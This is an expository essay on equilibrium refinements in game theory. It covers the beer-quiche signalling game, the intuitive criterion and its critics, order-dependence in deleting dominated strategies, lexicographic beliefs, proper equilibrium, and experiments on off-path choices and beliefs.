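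The best-known example comes from In-Koo Cho and David Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Ann is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only she knows which. She has beer or quiche for breakfast. Bob sees what she has, then decides whether to challenge her to a duel. Ann prefers beer if she is strong and quiche if she is weak. Her preferred breakfast is worth 1 to her, and avoiding a duel is worth 2. Bob gets 1 if he duels a weak Ann or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

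| | Bob duels | Bob doesn't duel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Ann has quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Weak Ann has beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Strong Ann has quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Strong Ann has beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

### Two equilibria

Bob is willing to duel only if he thinks Ann is at least 1/2 likely to be weak. Her breakfast can't reveal her type in equilibrium. If only a strong Ann had beer, Bob would duel anyone who had quiche. A weak Ann would then get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so she would have beer too. If only a weak Ann had beer, she would face a duel and get 0, but she could get 3 by switching to quiche.

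That leaves two kinds of pooling equilibrium, in which both types have the same breakfast, either beer or quiche. Bob learns nothing from that breakfast, so he still thinks Ann is strong with probability 0.9 and doesn't duel.

If weak and strong Anns both have quiche, a weak Ann gets 3 and a strong Ann gets 2. A strong Ann would get 3 from beer if Bob left her alone, so the equilibrium requires that Bob be likely enough to duel a beer drinker. If he would duel with probability d, she would get 3 − 2d from beer, which is at most 2 only if d is at least 1/2. Bob must therefore believe that a beer drinker would be at least as likely to be weak as strong, even though only one Ann in ten is weak and a weak Ann dislikes beer.

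Nobody has beer, so Bayes' rule doesn't exclude this belief. Sequential equilibrium doesn't exclude it either, because the theorist can choose the trembles. It is enough to assume that a weak Ann is at least nine times as likely as a strong one to have beer by mistake.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, that takes account of what each type stands to gain. Applied to the equilibrium in which everyone has quiche, it has two steps:

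1. Compare what each type gets in the equilibrium with the most she could get from beer if Bob responded sensibly to some belief. A weak Ann already gets 3 and could get at most 2. A strong Ann gets 2 and could get 3.
2. Suppose Bob rules out the types that could not gain, and check whether a remaining type would then be sure to gain. Bob is now certain that a beer drinker is strong, so he doesn't duel her. A strong Ann gets 3 instead of 2, and the equilibrium fails.

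Cho and Kreps motivated the test with an imaginary speech, which Wolitzky (2024) describes in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course. In this game, Ann would tell Bob to believe she is strong, because a weak Ann would have no reason to have beer and make the speech.

The equilibrium in which everyone has beer passes the same test. A strong Ann gets 3 from beer and could get at most 2 from quiche, while a weak Ann gets 2 from beer and could get 3 from quiche. Bob therefore concludes that an Ann who has quiche is weak, and he duels her. A weak Ann would then get 1 from quiche, so she stays with beer. Milchtaich notes that this equilibrium also becomes an agnostic sequential equilibrium if we allow only such beliefs, but that neither of the two equilibria is one without this restriction.

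The test needs a stronger assumption than Bob's inference about Ann in the outside-option game, where setting off and heading south was a mistake whatever Bob did. A weak Ann could gain from having beer if Bob duelled only quiche eaters, since it would bring her 2 rather than 1. The test rules beer out for her only because she gets 3 in the equilibrium under examination. *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games* (Sobel, Stole and Zapater, 1990) makes this explicit by replacing the equilibrium path with an outside option that has a sure payoff. A weak Ann then chooses between a certain 3 and a beer that brings at most 2.

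### Divinity and D1

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if she could not gain at all. Suppose a weak Ann got 1.8 instead of 3 from eating quiche without a duel. She could now gain from beer, so Bob may still believe that a beer drinker is weak, and the equilibrium in which both types eat quiche passes. But a weak Ann would gain only if the probability of a duel was below 0.1, whereas a strong Ann would gain whenever it was below 0.5. Since any response that would tempt a weak Ann would also tempt a strong one, but not the other way round, the D1 criterion requires Bob to give a weak Ann probability 0. Divinity, a milder test that Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987, only requires that his probability that Ann is weak not rise above 0.1, its value before breakfast. Under either test he would not duel a beer drinker, so the equilibrium fails. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic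 Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, identify a class of games in which universal divinity, a stricter form of divinity, leaves exactly one outcome.

### Stiglitz's objection

Cho and Kreps reported an objection from Joseph Stiglitz. If Bob takes beer as proof of strength, every strong Ann should have beer, and he should conclude that anyone still having quiche is weak. He would then duel her, and she would get 1 from quiche instead of the 3 that the first step of the test assumed. The test changes what Bob believes about Ann when she has beer, but not what he believes when she has quiche.

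In this game, the equilibrium with quiche still fails after we correct the inconsistency. A weak Ann would switch to beer, so beer would no longer prove strength. But Bob would still think a beer drinker was strong with probability 0.9, so he would not duel her. A strong Ann would keep her payoff of 3, and both types would drink beer.

The correction matters more in Michael Spence's model of the job market, which Zeng (2025) uses in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. Workers produce either 1 or 2, and firms pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. An amount m of education costs a less productive worker m and a more productive one m/2, and doesn't raise the productivity of either. Suppose 10 per cent of workers are less productive. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9.

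In this equilibrium, nobody chooses an education level of 0.15. A firm would pay at most 2, so a less productive worker who chose it would get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, while a more productive one could get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925. According to the intuitive criterion, firms should therefore conclude that anyone with this education is more productive and pay 2, so the equilibrium fails. In the only outcome that passes, the more productive workers choose an education level of 1. They get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the others get 1, so everyone is worse off than with no education. This is true however rare the less productive workers are.

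If firms drew this conclusion, they would also have to conclude that workers with no education were less productive, and pay them 1. Those workers would then prefer to get the education, which brings them 1.85. Once everyone had it, firms would pay 1.9 and the more productive workers would get 1.9 − 0.075 = 1.825, which is less than they started with, so they would have no reason to get the education.

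George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite therefore argued in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993) that the logical foundations of some of these tests are problematic. In their alternative, the receiver interprets an unexpected signal by looking for another equilibrium in which senders use it. Roughly, that equilibrium defeats the original one if every type that uses the signal there prefers it. This test keeps the job-market equilibrium without education when less productive workers are rare, but it also keeps both breakfast equilibria. The quiche equilibrium survives because both types choose beer in the other equilibrium, and a weak Ann prefers the one with quiche.

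Zeng argues further that because a strong Ann prefers the equilibrium with beer, Bob should expect her to have it. A weak Ann who had quiche would then reveal that she is weak and get 1, so she has beer too and gets 2. This reasoning selects beer in the breakfast game, and it selects no education in the job market as long as less productive workers make up no more than half. In some other games, however, the equilibria beat one another in a cycle, so Zeng's comparison selects none.

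A defender of the intuitive criterion can reply that it tests a settled convention. If Bob has seen hundreds of people having quiche and nine in ten were strong, one beer drinker gives him little reason to change his mind about quiche eaters. This is a fair answer for the first person who departs from the convention, but it does not address what happens once others copy her. In the job market, copying removes the gain that made the departure attractive.

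Other theorists avoid relying on interpretations of unsent signals. In a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti, which Wolitzky presents, Bob has to give up a little of his payoff to find out what Ann had for breakfast. If everyone has quiche, looking tells him nothing, so he doesn't look. He then can't single out beer drinkers to duel, so a strong Ann has beer. Everyone can't have beer either, because Bob again wouldn't look and a weak Ann would switch to quiche. When the loss from looking is small, a weak Ann has quiche just often enough to make looking worthwhile for Bob. Both breakfasts then occur, so Bayes' rule determines all his beliefs. As the loss shrinks to zero, the probability that a weak Ann has quiche also shrinks to zero, and the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which everyone has beer.

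### Signals in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter tested the criteria against one another in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990; journal version 1994). They ran 13 sessions with students at three American universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each round, six people formed three anonymous pairs at random. The sender learned which of two equally likely types she was and chose one of three signals, and the receiver chose one of three responses. Most games lasted ten rounds.

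Six of the games had two equilibria, only one of which passed a given test. The table shows how often play matched each equilibrium in rounds 6 to 10 of four of these games.

| Test that separates the two equilibria | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
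| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |

The intuitive criterion did well in the game designed to test it. In one group that continued for 20 rounds, every outcome in the last ten matched the equilibrium that passes the criterion. But in the divinity game, both equilibria pass it, and together they account for only 53 per cent of outcomes. Banks and colleagues concluded that no test predicted well in every game.

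Most of the failures came from senders. The prediction for all six games was that both types would send the same signal, but senders tended to choose the signal of whichever equilibrium paid their own type more. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, 90 per cent of the type that did better in the intuitive equilibrium sent that equilibrium's signal, compared with only 50 per cent of the other type. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the beer–quiche game itself in an experiment published in 1992, and Banks and colleagues report that the senders' choices there also depended on their type.

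Receivers learn from what senders do in the early rounds. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), Brandts and Holt changed the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which passed the test. Players then adjusted differently, and the less refined equilibrium could become the more common one. For example, if most of the players who have beer in the first few rounds are weak, receivers learn to duel beer drinkers, strong players learn to avoid beer, and everyone may settle on quiche. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* fitted a learning model to behaviour of this kind and found that Brandts and Holt's account captured which way players switched but not how fast.

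Experiments on financial decisions give some support to Stiglitz's objection. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports that reasoning like the intuitive criterion's often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for the players. In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) had participants make decisions where a firm knew more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted their choices poorly, and Mailath and colleagues' alternative described them better.

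### Learning what a signal means

In 2018, Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He used learning to justify restrictions on beliefs. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers meet repeatedly, and senders who don't know how receivers will respond to a signal sometimes try it to find out. A signal that nobody sends in the long run has therefore been sent in the past, and receivers have learned who tends to send it. Wolitzky points out that this is why the approach escapes Stiglitz's objection.

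In the breakfast game, a strong Ann has more reason than a weak one to try beer. If receivers duel beer drinkers with probability b and quiche eaters with probability q, beer is at least as good as quiche for a weak Ann when 2 − 2b ≥ 3 − 2q, or q − b ≥ 1/2. For a strong Ann, beer is better whenever q − b is above −1/2. So whenever beer is at least as good as quiche for a weak Ann, it is strictly better for a strong one. Patient strong senders therefore experiment with beer at least as often as weak ones, and receivers learn that a beer drinker is weak with probability at most 0.1, the same as the probability for senders overall. This is far below the 1/2 that would make a duel worthwhile, so the equilibrium with quiche cannot last.

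This belief is weaker than the intuitive criterion's certainty that a beer drinker is strong, but it is enough here, and it comes from experience. Daniel Clark and Fudenberg's later learning model (2021) leads to a test that is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game. But the conclusions depend on patient senders who experiment for good reasons. Brandts and Holt's participants played only a few rounds, and the habits they brought to the first ones could influence how they were playing by the end.

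### Believing that someone made a senseless choice

Sequential equilibrium can allow even stranger beliefs than Bob's about beer. In Renault, Solan and Vieille's *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), two players take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs something to try. The risky option is either good and occasionally pays off, or bad and never does. Each player sees the other's choices but not the results. One success proves that the option is good, so a player who has had one should keep choosing it whatever the other does. If Ann tries the risky option and later chooses the safe one, Bob ought to conclude that she has had no success.

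However, sequential equilibrium allows him to conclude the opposite. Suppose the equilibrium has Ann choose the risky option this time whether or not she has succeeded, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has. Let a successful Ann choose the safe option by mistake with probability ε, and an unsuccessful one with the much smaller probability ε². If Bob sees her choose it, the probability that she has succeeded is

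0.1ε / (0.1ε + 0.9ε²) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9ε),

which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Bob becomes certain that the option is good because Ann stopped using it.

Renault and colleagues construct an equilibrium that relies on such beliefs. If a player who has already tried the risky option departs from the plan, the other becomes convinced that the option is good and chooses it forever. This deters departures, because the departing player can no longer learn anything from the other's choices. Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack use a similar belief in an earlier model in which players can talk. Once one player has convinced the other of a success, the other keeps believing in it even after seeing the first choose the safe option.

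Renault and colleagues rule these beliefs out. In what they call a reasonable equilibrium, a player who sees the other choose the safe option concludes that all the other's earlier trials failed, and learns nothing new if the other then goes straight back to the risky option. Cho's extension of the intuitive criterion beyond signalling games implies the same restriction, but the case for it is stronger here than in the breakfast game. A successful player loses by abandoning a good option whatever anyone else does, so Bob doesn't need to assume that she was sure of some equilibrium payoff, and Stiglitz's objection does not apply.

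The restriction affects the predictions. Renault and colleagues prove that a reasonable equilibrium always exists, but sometimes only if players choose at random. Without the restriction, there is always an equilibrium in which they don't. If the risky option is bad, players try it about 2.3 times as often as would be best for them jointly in some Nash equilibria, but at most twice as often in reasonable equilibria without randomising.

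## A three-by-two game: how the order of deleting dominated moves changes the answer

In the breakfast game, Bob discounted the possibility that a weak Ann had chosen beer, because she had less to gain from it. Deleting dominated strategies one after another also discards possibilities, and the order of deletion can change the prediction. A short note from the University of Waterloo shows this with a game in which Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column without seeing her choice. Ann's payoffs come first.

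| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann plays B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. It pays Ann the same as T if Bob goes left and 2 more if he goes right. It pays her 1 more than B if he goes left and the same if he goes right. We can therefore start with either T or B:

- If we delete T first, right gives Bob 1 for certain, while left gives him 1 against M and 0 against B. Right weakly dominates left, so we delete left. Ann gets 2 from either remaining row, and play ends at (2, 1).
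- If we delete B first, left gives Bob 1 for certain, while right gives him 1 against M and 0 against T. We delete right, and play ends at (1, 1).

If we delete T and B together, only M remains. Bob then gets 1 from either column, so Ann could get 1 or 2.

Bob expects M, so his choice depends on which of the other two rows he thinks is more likely. If he gives T probability t and B probability b, his expected payoff is 1 − b from left and 1 − t from right, so he chooses left if t is larger than b. Deleting T first amounts to treating it as infinitely less likely than B. Hillas and Kohlberg criticised the same kind of assumption in the burning-money argument, where the order happened not to matter.

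Always deleting every weakly dominated strategy at once would settle the order, but Hillas and Kohlberg object that this treats the strategies deleted in one round as equally likely. In one of their games, the rule removes two rows together and eventually leaves a single outcome. At that outcome, playing one of those rows by mistake would not change the player's payoff, while playing the other would lower it by 1 and so seems much less likely. If we delete only the row with the lower payoff at first, the procedure stops with two rows and two columns left. In a game from lecture notes at CWI, a Dutch research institute, the rule leaves Ann with two equally good rows. Deleting just one of Bob's two dominated columns first leaves her with a single row, which depends on the column deleted.

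### Why strict dominance is different

In finite games, deleting strictly dominated strategies gives the same result in any order. Itzhak Gilboa, Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel proved this in 1990, and *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (Apt, 2010) gives a short proof. If a strategy s is strictly dominated, some strategy that dominates it is not itself strictly dominated, because a finite chain of better strategies has to end. That strategy can't be deleted in this round, and it still gives a higher payoff than s in every remaining column. So a strategy that could have been deleted in one round can still be deleted in the next, and every order ends with the same game.

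Weak dominance lacks this property because it may depend on a single column. In the three-by-two game, M beats B only if Bob goes left. After we delete T and then left, M and B are equally good, so B can stay.

The proof that order doesn't matter for strict dominance needs the game to be finite. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) describes a single player who picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one. If we delete everything above 1/2 and then everything below it, 1/2 survives because nothing is left to dominate it. We could have ended with any other number, or with none.

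The order stops mattering if deleted strategies can still be used to delete others, but in this example no strategy then survives. We also have to remember the deleted strategies' payoffs, which is more work in a large game. Crescenzi also constructs a game in which the ordinary procedure gives the same result in every order but keeps strategies that this wider procedure removes.

### Caution against belief in rationality

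A strategy escapes weak dominance exactly when it is a best choice for some belief that gives every combination of the others' strategies a positive probability. Avoiding weakly dominated strategies is therefore a form of caution. In 1992 the economist Larry Samuelson pointed out that such caution conflicts with being certain that the other player is cautious too. Barelli and Galanis (2013), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, explain the difficulty, known as the inclusion–exclusion problem, with this game:

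| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes up | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann goes down | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

If Bob is cautious, he assigns some probability to Ann playing down, so he plays left. If Ann is cautious, she must assign some probability to Bob playing right. She therefore cannot also be certain that Bob is rational and cautious, because that would require her to assign no probability to right.

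### Infinitely unlikely but still possible

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, give each player an ordered list of theories about the others instead of a single probability distribution. A player compares her options using the first theory and turns to each later one only to break remaining ties. These beliefs are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using later letters only when the earlier ones match.

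Suppose Ann's first theory is that Bob goes left, and her second is that he goes right. Up is better if he goes left, so she goes up. Bob's first theory is that she goes up, and his second is that she goes down. Left and right both give him 1 if she goes up, but if she goes down, left gives him 2 and right gives him 0, so he goes left. Ann thinks right is infinitely less likely than left, but she has not ruled it out. She can therefore be cautious and still expect Bob to be rational.

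These lists also avoid dividing zero by zero, because a player has a theory to use after any surprise if every possibility appears somewhere in her list. Blume and colleagues show that in finite games a list of theories can stand in for a sequence of vanishing trembles. For example, if Ann puts weight 1 − r on her first theory and r on her second, her choices match those of the list as r shrinks to zero. In two-player games, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when lists that include every strategy can support it.

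In a sequential equilibrium, players use their later theories only after something has contradicted the earlier ones, so they can make weakly dominated choices, such as the chain's plan to fight in Trockel's game. Cautious players with lexicographic beliefs never make such choices, because they also use their later theories to break ties before anything surprising happens.

### How far players can reason

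In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) consider players who are both rational and cautious, both assume that the other is, both assume that the other assumes this, and so on. "Assuming" something here means considering it infinitely more likely than its opposite. They prove that the strategies these players can use form a self-admissible set. No strategy in such a set is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or when the opponent is limited to strategies in the set. A further condition covers strategies that give exactly the same payoffs as a mixture of others. Every self-admissible set can arise this way, given a suitable choice of the beliefs the players might hold.

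Repeatedly deleting all weakly dominated strategies leaves one self-admissible set, but there may be others. In the outside-option game, deletion leads Ann and Bob to meet in the north, but Ann staying home while Bob plans to go south is also self-admissible. Suppose the only possibility Bob considers is that Ann expects him to go south. Setting off would then be irrational for her whichever way she went, so if she did set off, he would be free to think she was probably heading south.

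This changes if Bob considers every cautious belief that Ann could hold. Under one such belief, Ann expects him to go north, so she sets off and goes north herself. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he reasons as in forward induction and goes north. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that when the model includes all such beliefs, m levels of assuming rationality allow exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. Forward induction therefore depends on Bob treating as possible some types of Ann that he may never have encountered.

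Their last result is that, except in trivial games, nobody can satisfy all the infinitely many levels of this reasoning if the model includes every cautious belief and similar players have similar beliefs. At each level, Ann has to consider another group of Bobs, those who reason that far but no further, infinitely less likely than the Bobs who reason further. Her list of theories is finite, so she eventually runs out of theories. In any particular finite game, finitely many levels are enough to finish the deletion, but no fixed number works for every game.

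Other researchers have found ways around this result. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, show that all the levels can hold together if similar players are allowed to have very different beliefs. Barelli and Galanis still require similar players to have similar beliefs, but they give each player one ordinary belief and a collection of sets of the opponent's strategies for breaking ties. All the levels can hold together in their model too. The impossibility therefore seems to come from how Brandenburger and colleagues represent beliefs, and it does not show that mutual caution is incoherent.

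### One round of caution

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, recommend deleting weakly dominated strategies in a single round, then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. The same procedure gave the strategies open to Ben-Porath's players in the centipede game.

Dekel and Fudenberg use slight doubts about payoffs to justify one round of weak deletion followed by repeated strict deletion. Ann knows her own payoffs, so she can avoid her own weakly dominated strategies. Further deletion requires Bob to predict what she will avoid. If there is a tiny chance that she has unusual payoffs, she might play anything, and this can overturn a weak dominance that depends on one unlikely row. A small enough chance cannot overturn a strict dominance. So the idea that players should be cautious because anything might happen supports only one round of weak deletion.

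In Samuelson's game, the procedure deletes right and then down, so Ann goes up and Bob goes left. In the three-by-two game, it deletes T and B and stops, leaving open whether Ann gets 1 or 2. The burning-money argument would end after its first step. An example from Barelli and Galanis shows what is at stake:

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Ann plays M | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
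| Ann plays D | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better by tossing a coin between U and M than by playing D, whatever Bob does, so D is deleted first. Right then weakly dominates left. Repeated weak deletion removes left and then U, and predicts M and right. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure stops after removing D. Suppose Bob is nearly sure that Ann will play M, which pays him 2 either way. Compared with going right, going left gains him 3 if she plays D and loses him 3 if she plays U, so he should go left if he thinks she is more likely to play D than U. Repeated weak deletion rules this out because D is dominated, but Ann might well prefer D if her payoffs are unusual.

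Hillas and Kohlberg consider Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure the one well-motivated way to strengthen repeated strict deletion, but it can be too permissive. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* by Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) considers a short centipede game in which Ann moves first, Bob second and Carol last. The procedure allows Bob to treat Ann's pass as a sign that Carol will pass too. Asheim and Brunnschweiler add the requirement that one player's move is no evidence about another player. Backward induction then follows whenever each player moves only once and there are no ties. If Ann also makes the last move, Bob may still treat her pass as evidence about what she will do there.

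### Costly mistakes

Trembling-hand perfection lets the theorist choose which mistakes are likelier, and Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that this can rescue an implausible equilibrium. In the example, which Dán (2025) also uses in *Computational Game Theory*, Ann and Bob each choose a, b or c and always receive the same payoff as each other:

| | Bob chooses a | Bob chooses b | Bob chooses c |
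|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses a | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Ann chooses b | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Ann chooses c | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without c, this is a two-by-two game in which a weakly dominates b. Both choosing b is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't perfect, because a is better if there is any chance that the other player will choose a. Adding c makes this equilibrium perfect. Suppose Bob means to choose b but slips to a with probability x and to c with probability y. Ann then expects x − 9y from a and −7y from b, so b is better if y is more than half of x, as it is when the two slips are equally likely.

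b dominates c only weakly, because both pay −7 against c, but adding a strictly dominated move can cause the same problem. Lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH (2015) add a third move for the trader to the market-entry game. It pays the trader −2 if the chain fights and −1 if it accommodates, so staying out, which pays 1, strictly dominates it. The chain gets 2 from fighting this move and 1 from accommodating it. If the trader is more than twice as likely to make this move by mistake as to enter normally by mistake, the chain prefers to fight, and "stay out, fight" becomes perfect.

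Myerson's remedy, proper equilibrium, requires players to make worse mistakes much less often. If a player loses more by one mistake than by another, the worse mistake's probability can be at most ε times the other's, and the equilibrium must be the limit of such behaviour as ε goes to zero. When both players nearly always choose b, Bob loses almost nothing by slipping to a but about 7 by slipping to c. This makes y tiny compared with x, so Ann prefers a and the equilibrium fails. The chain's threat fails too, because the trader loses 3 by the added move and 1 by ordinary entry. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect. In Blume and colleagues' terms, if Bob prefers one strategy to another, Ann must consider the preferred one infinitely more likely.

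Proper equilibrium allows both outcomes of the three-by-two game. If Ann expects Bob to go left, slipping from M to T lowers her payoff by almost nothing and slipping to B lowers it by about 1. T is then the likelier slip, so Bob should indeed go left. If she expects him to go right, slipping to T lowers her payoff by about 2 and slipping to B by almost nothing, so B is likelier and he should go right. Ann's losses from mistakes can therefore justify either order of deletion, depending on what she already expects Bob to do.

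## A choice experiment of 2025: what people infer from a mistake

Myerson's theory assumes that people make a mistake far less often when it would lose them more, and Selten's lets the theorist decide how likely each mistake is. Experiments could show how people err and what others conclude from it, but data are scarce because players seldom reach points off the equilibrium path. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give an example from an experiment by Charness and Rabin. The first player could end the game with 550 units each, or let the second player choose between 400 each and a split of 750 for the first player and 375 for the second. Only 5 of the 66 first players left the choice to the second, so waiting for the second players' turn would have shown what only five people do. Instead, the experimenters asked all 66 second players in advance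 what they would choose if given the choice, a technique called the strategy method.

### Asking for every choice in advance

Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. In an older method, participants wrote down their reasons for each choice as they played. Selten instead had participants play the game in the ordinary way first and then write a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten (1997), in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, applied the method to a market with two sellers and 20 periods. Their participants typically did not form expectations or optimise. Most experimenters now use a simpler version that asks participants only for a choice at each decision point.

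If people care only about the ending that play reaches, asking for their choices in advance should not change those choices. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of advance choices with ordinary play. Of these, 16 found no difference, 4 found a difference and 9 had mixed results. Punishment tended to be weaker when people chose in advance. In one game where punishing was cheap, 42 per cent of players punished a selfish move they had just seen, but none chose to punish it when asked in advance.

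Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, object that people may also care about what they would have done. For example, a responder in the ultimatum game may like to see herself as someone who refuses insulting offers, and she loses nothing by promising to refuse if no such offer comes. In their online experiment, 92 per cent of responders accepted when they answered only the offer they received, and the rate was 20 points lower among those who had to answer every possible offer in advance. People were harsher in advance in this experiment but tended to be milder in Brandts and Charness's survey, so no simple correction would fix both.

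*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants. Choosing responses in advance, rather than after seeing the other player's move, did not seem to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in mistakes. Experiments on mistakes should therefore have participants respond to actual moves.

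### Bets on events that will not happen

The strategy method collects choices, but a theory of off-path play also needs beliefs. Experimenters often measure beliefs by offering bets, since a person who thinks an event likely will bet on it. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) uses the outside-option game to explain why this fails off the path. Suppose Ann stays home because she and Bob would both go south if she set off, and an experimenter wants to check that Bob would expect her to go south.

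The experimenter could wait until Ann sets off and then offer Bob a bet, but she never sets off. Asking Bob beforehand how likely she is to set off and go south doesn't help either, because the answer is 0, and so is the probability that she sets off at all. The experimenter also can't learn Ann's belief about Bob by offering her a bet on where he would go, because she knows that she will stay home and that nobody will settle the bet.

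Requiring Ann to set off would produce data, but perhaps about different beliefs. When she can stay home, she may expect Bob to reason by forward induction and go north. When she can't, Bob learns nothing from her setting off, and she may expect him to go south.

The difficulty comes from sequential rationality, which requires a player to choose what is best given her beliefs when she chooses. Suppose that before the game, when Bob is certain that Ann will stay home, he can choose between a bet that pays 1 if she sets off and goes south, and a payment of 0.5 if she sets off in either direction. Let e be the probability he gives to her setting off, and m the probability he gives to her going south if she does. The bet is worth em and the payment 0.5e. When e is 0, both are worth nothing, so he may choose either, whatever m is. If e is positive, however small, he should take the bet when m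 is above 0.5. The experimenter could then work out m by offering other amounts instead of 0.5.

Siniscalchi's structural rationality makes players behave as though e were positive. He defines a perturbation of a player's beliefs as a sequence of probability distributions p₁, p₂, … over the others' strategies. Each distribution gives positive probability to strategies that would let play reach each of the player's information sets, and the beliefs it implies there approach the player's own. A strategy s is structurally rational if, for at least one perturbation,

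U(s, pₖ) ≥ U(t, pₖ) for every other strategy t and every k,

where U is the player's expected payoff at the start of the game. Like Selten's trembles, this makes players allow for surprises. But Siniscalchi does not choose one set of trembles for everyone, and a player may justify her strategy by any perturbation that fits her beliefs. *Foundations of Structural Preferences* (2022) describes this as caution without a fixed ranking of implausible events.

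Siniscalchi proves that a structurally rational strategy is also sequentially rational at every point the strategy itself does not rule out. The reverse holds for almost all payoffs, so the stricter requirement usually makes no difference, but it matters for bets because they are designed to create ties.

Ann voids her bet if she stays home, so Siniscalchi adds another step. Every player reports a strategy and places any bets. One player is then picked at random to play against the experimenter, who carries out the strategies the others reported. That player is equally likely to receive the payoff from the game, the winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for playing as reported. Bob's reported strategy specifies where he would go even if Ann stays home, so the experimenter can always settle her bet. Siniscalchi proves that if players are structurally rational and hold the same beliefs as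 in the original game, the bets reveal their beliefs at every information set without changing which strategies are rational.

In practice, the method depends on people responding to tiny incentives. If Bob thinks there is one chance in a million that Ann will set off, an accurate bet is worth almost nothing to him, and he may not bother to think about it.

Paying people to report their beliefs can also change how they play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites a repeated-game experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which this happened. One way to avoid the problem is to ask people who are not playing to report their beliefs instead.

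### Choosing boxes and balls

In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) report an online experiment they ran in June and October 2025. They recruited 225 people in the United Kingdom to make choices and another 225 to predict those choices.

Each chooser first saw nine boxes, one at a time. Every box held two balls marked with sums of money, and the chooser picked one ball. The smaller sum was £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the larger was £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20 more. In the next 27 rounds, the chooser saw two boxes, picked one, and then picked a ball from it. At the end, the computer selected one round at random and paid the chooser the sum on the ball picked in it.

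Suppose one box holds balls worth £1.35 and £1.45, and the other holds balls worth £0.95 and £1.05. A chooser who wants the most money picks the first box and then the £1.45 ball. Picking the second box is an off-path move because it rules out the largest sum. A chooser who does this should still take £1.05 rather than £0.95.

The predictors saw the same boxes and gave a probability for each choice. To reward accuracy, the computer drew two random numbers between 0 and 100, and a predictor won £3 if at least one was smaller than the percentage he had given to what the chooser actually did. If he reports r for a choice that he thinks has probability p, his chance of winning is

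p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²),

which is highest when r = p, so honesty pays best. In rounds with two boxes, he first gave the probability of each box. Then, for each box, he supposed that he had been matched with someone who had picked it and gave the probability of each ball. He therefore had to answer about the worse box even if he thought nobody would pick it.

### How often people erred

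Both groups treated mistakes as rare, but the predictors expected far more than there were.

| | Choosers | Predictors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Took the smaller sum when there was one box | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Picked the worse of two boxes | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Took the smaller sum after picking the better box | 1.78% | 12.80% |
| Took the smaller sum after picking the worse box | 12.68% | 18.51% |

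Costlier mistakes were rarer, as Myerson assumed, but only by a modest factor. According to Gonçalves and colleagues' regression, choosers facing a single box took the smaller sum about 3.5 per cent of the time when the mistake cost them 10p and about 1.2 per cent when it cost them £1.20. The predictors expected a steeper fall, from about 19 to 8 per cent.

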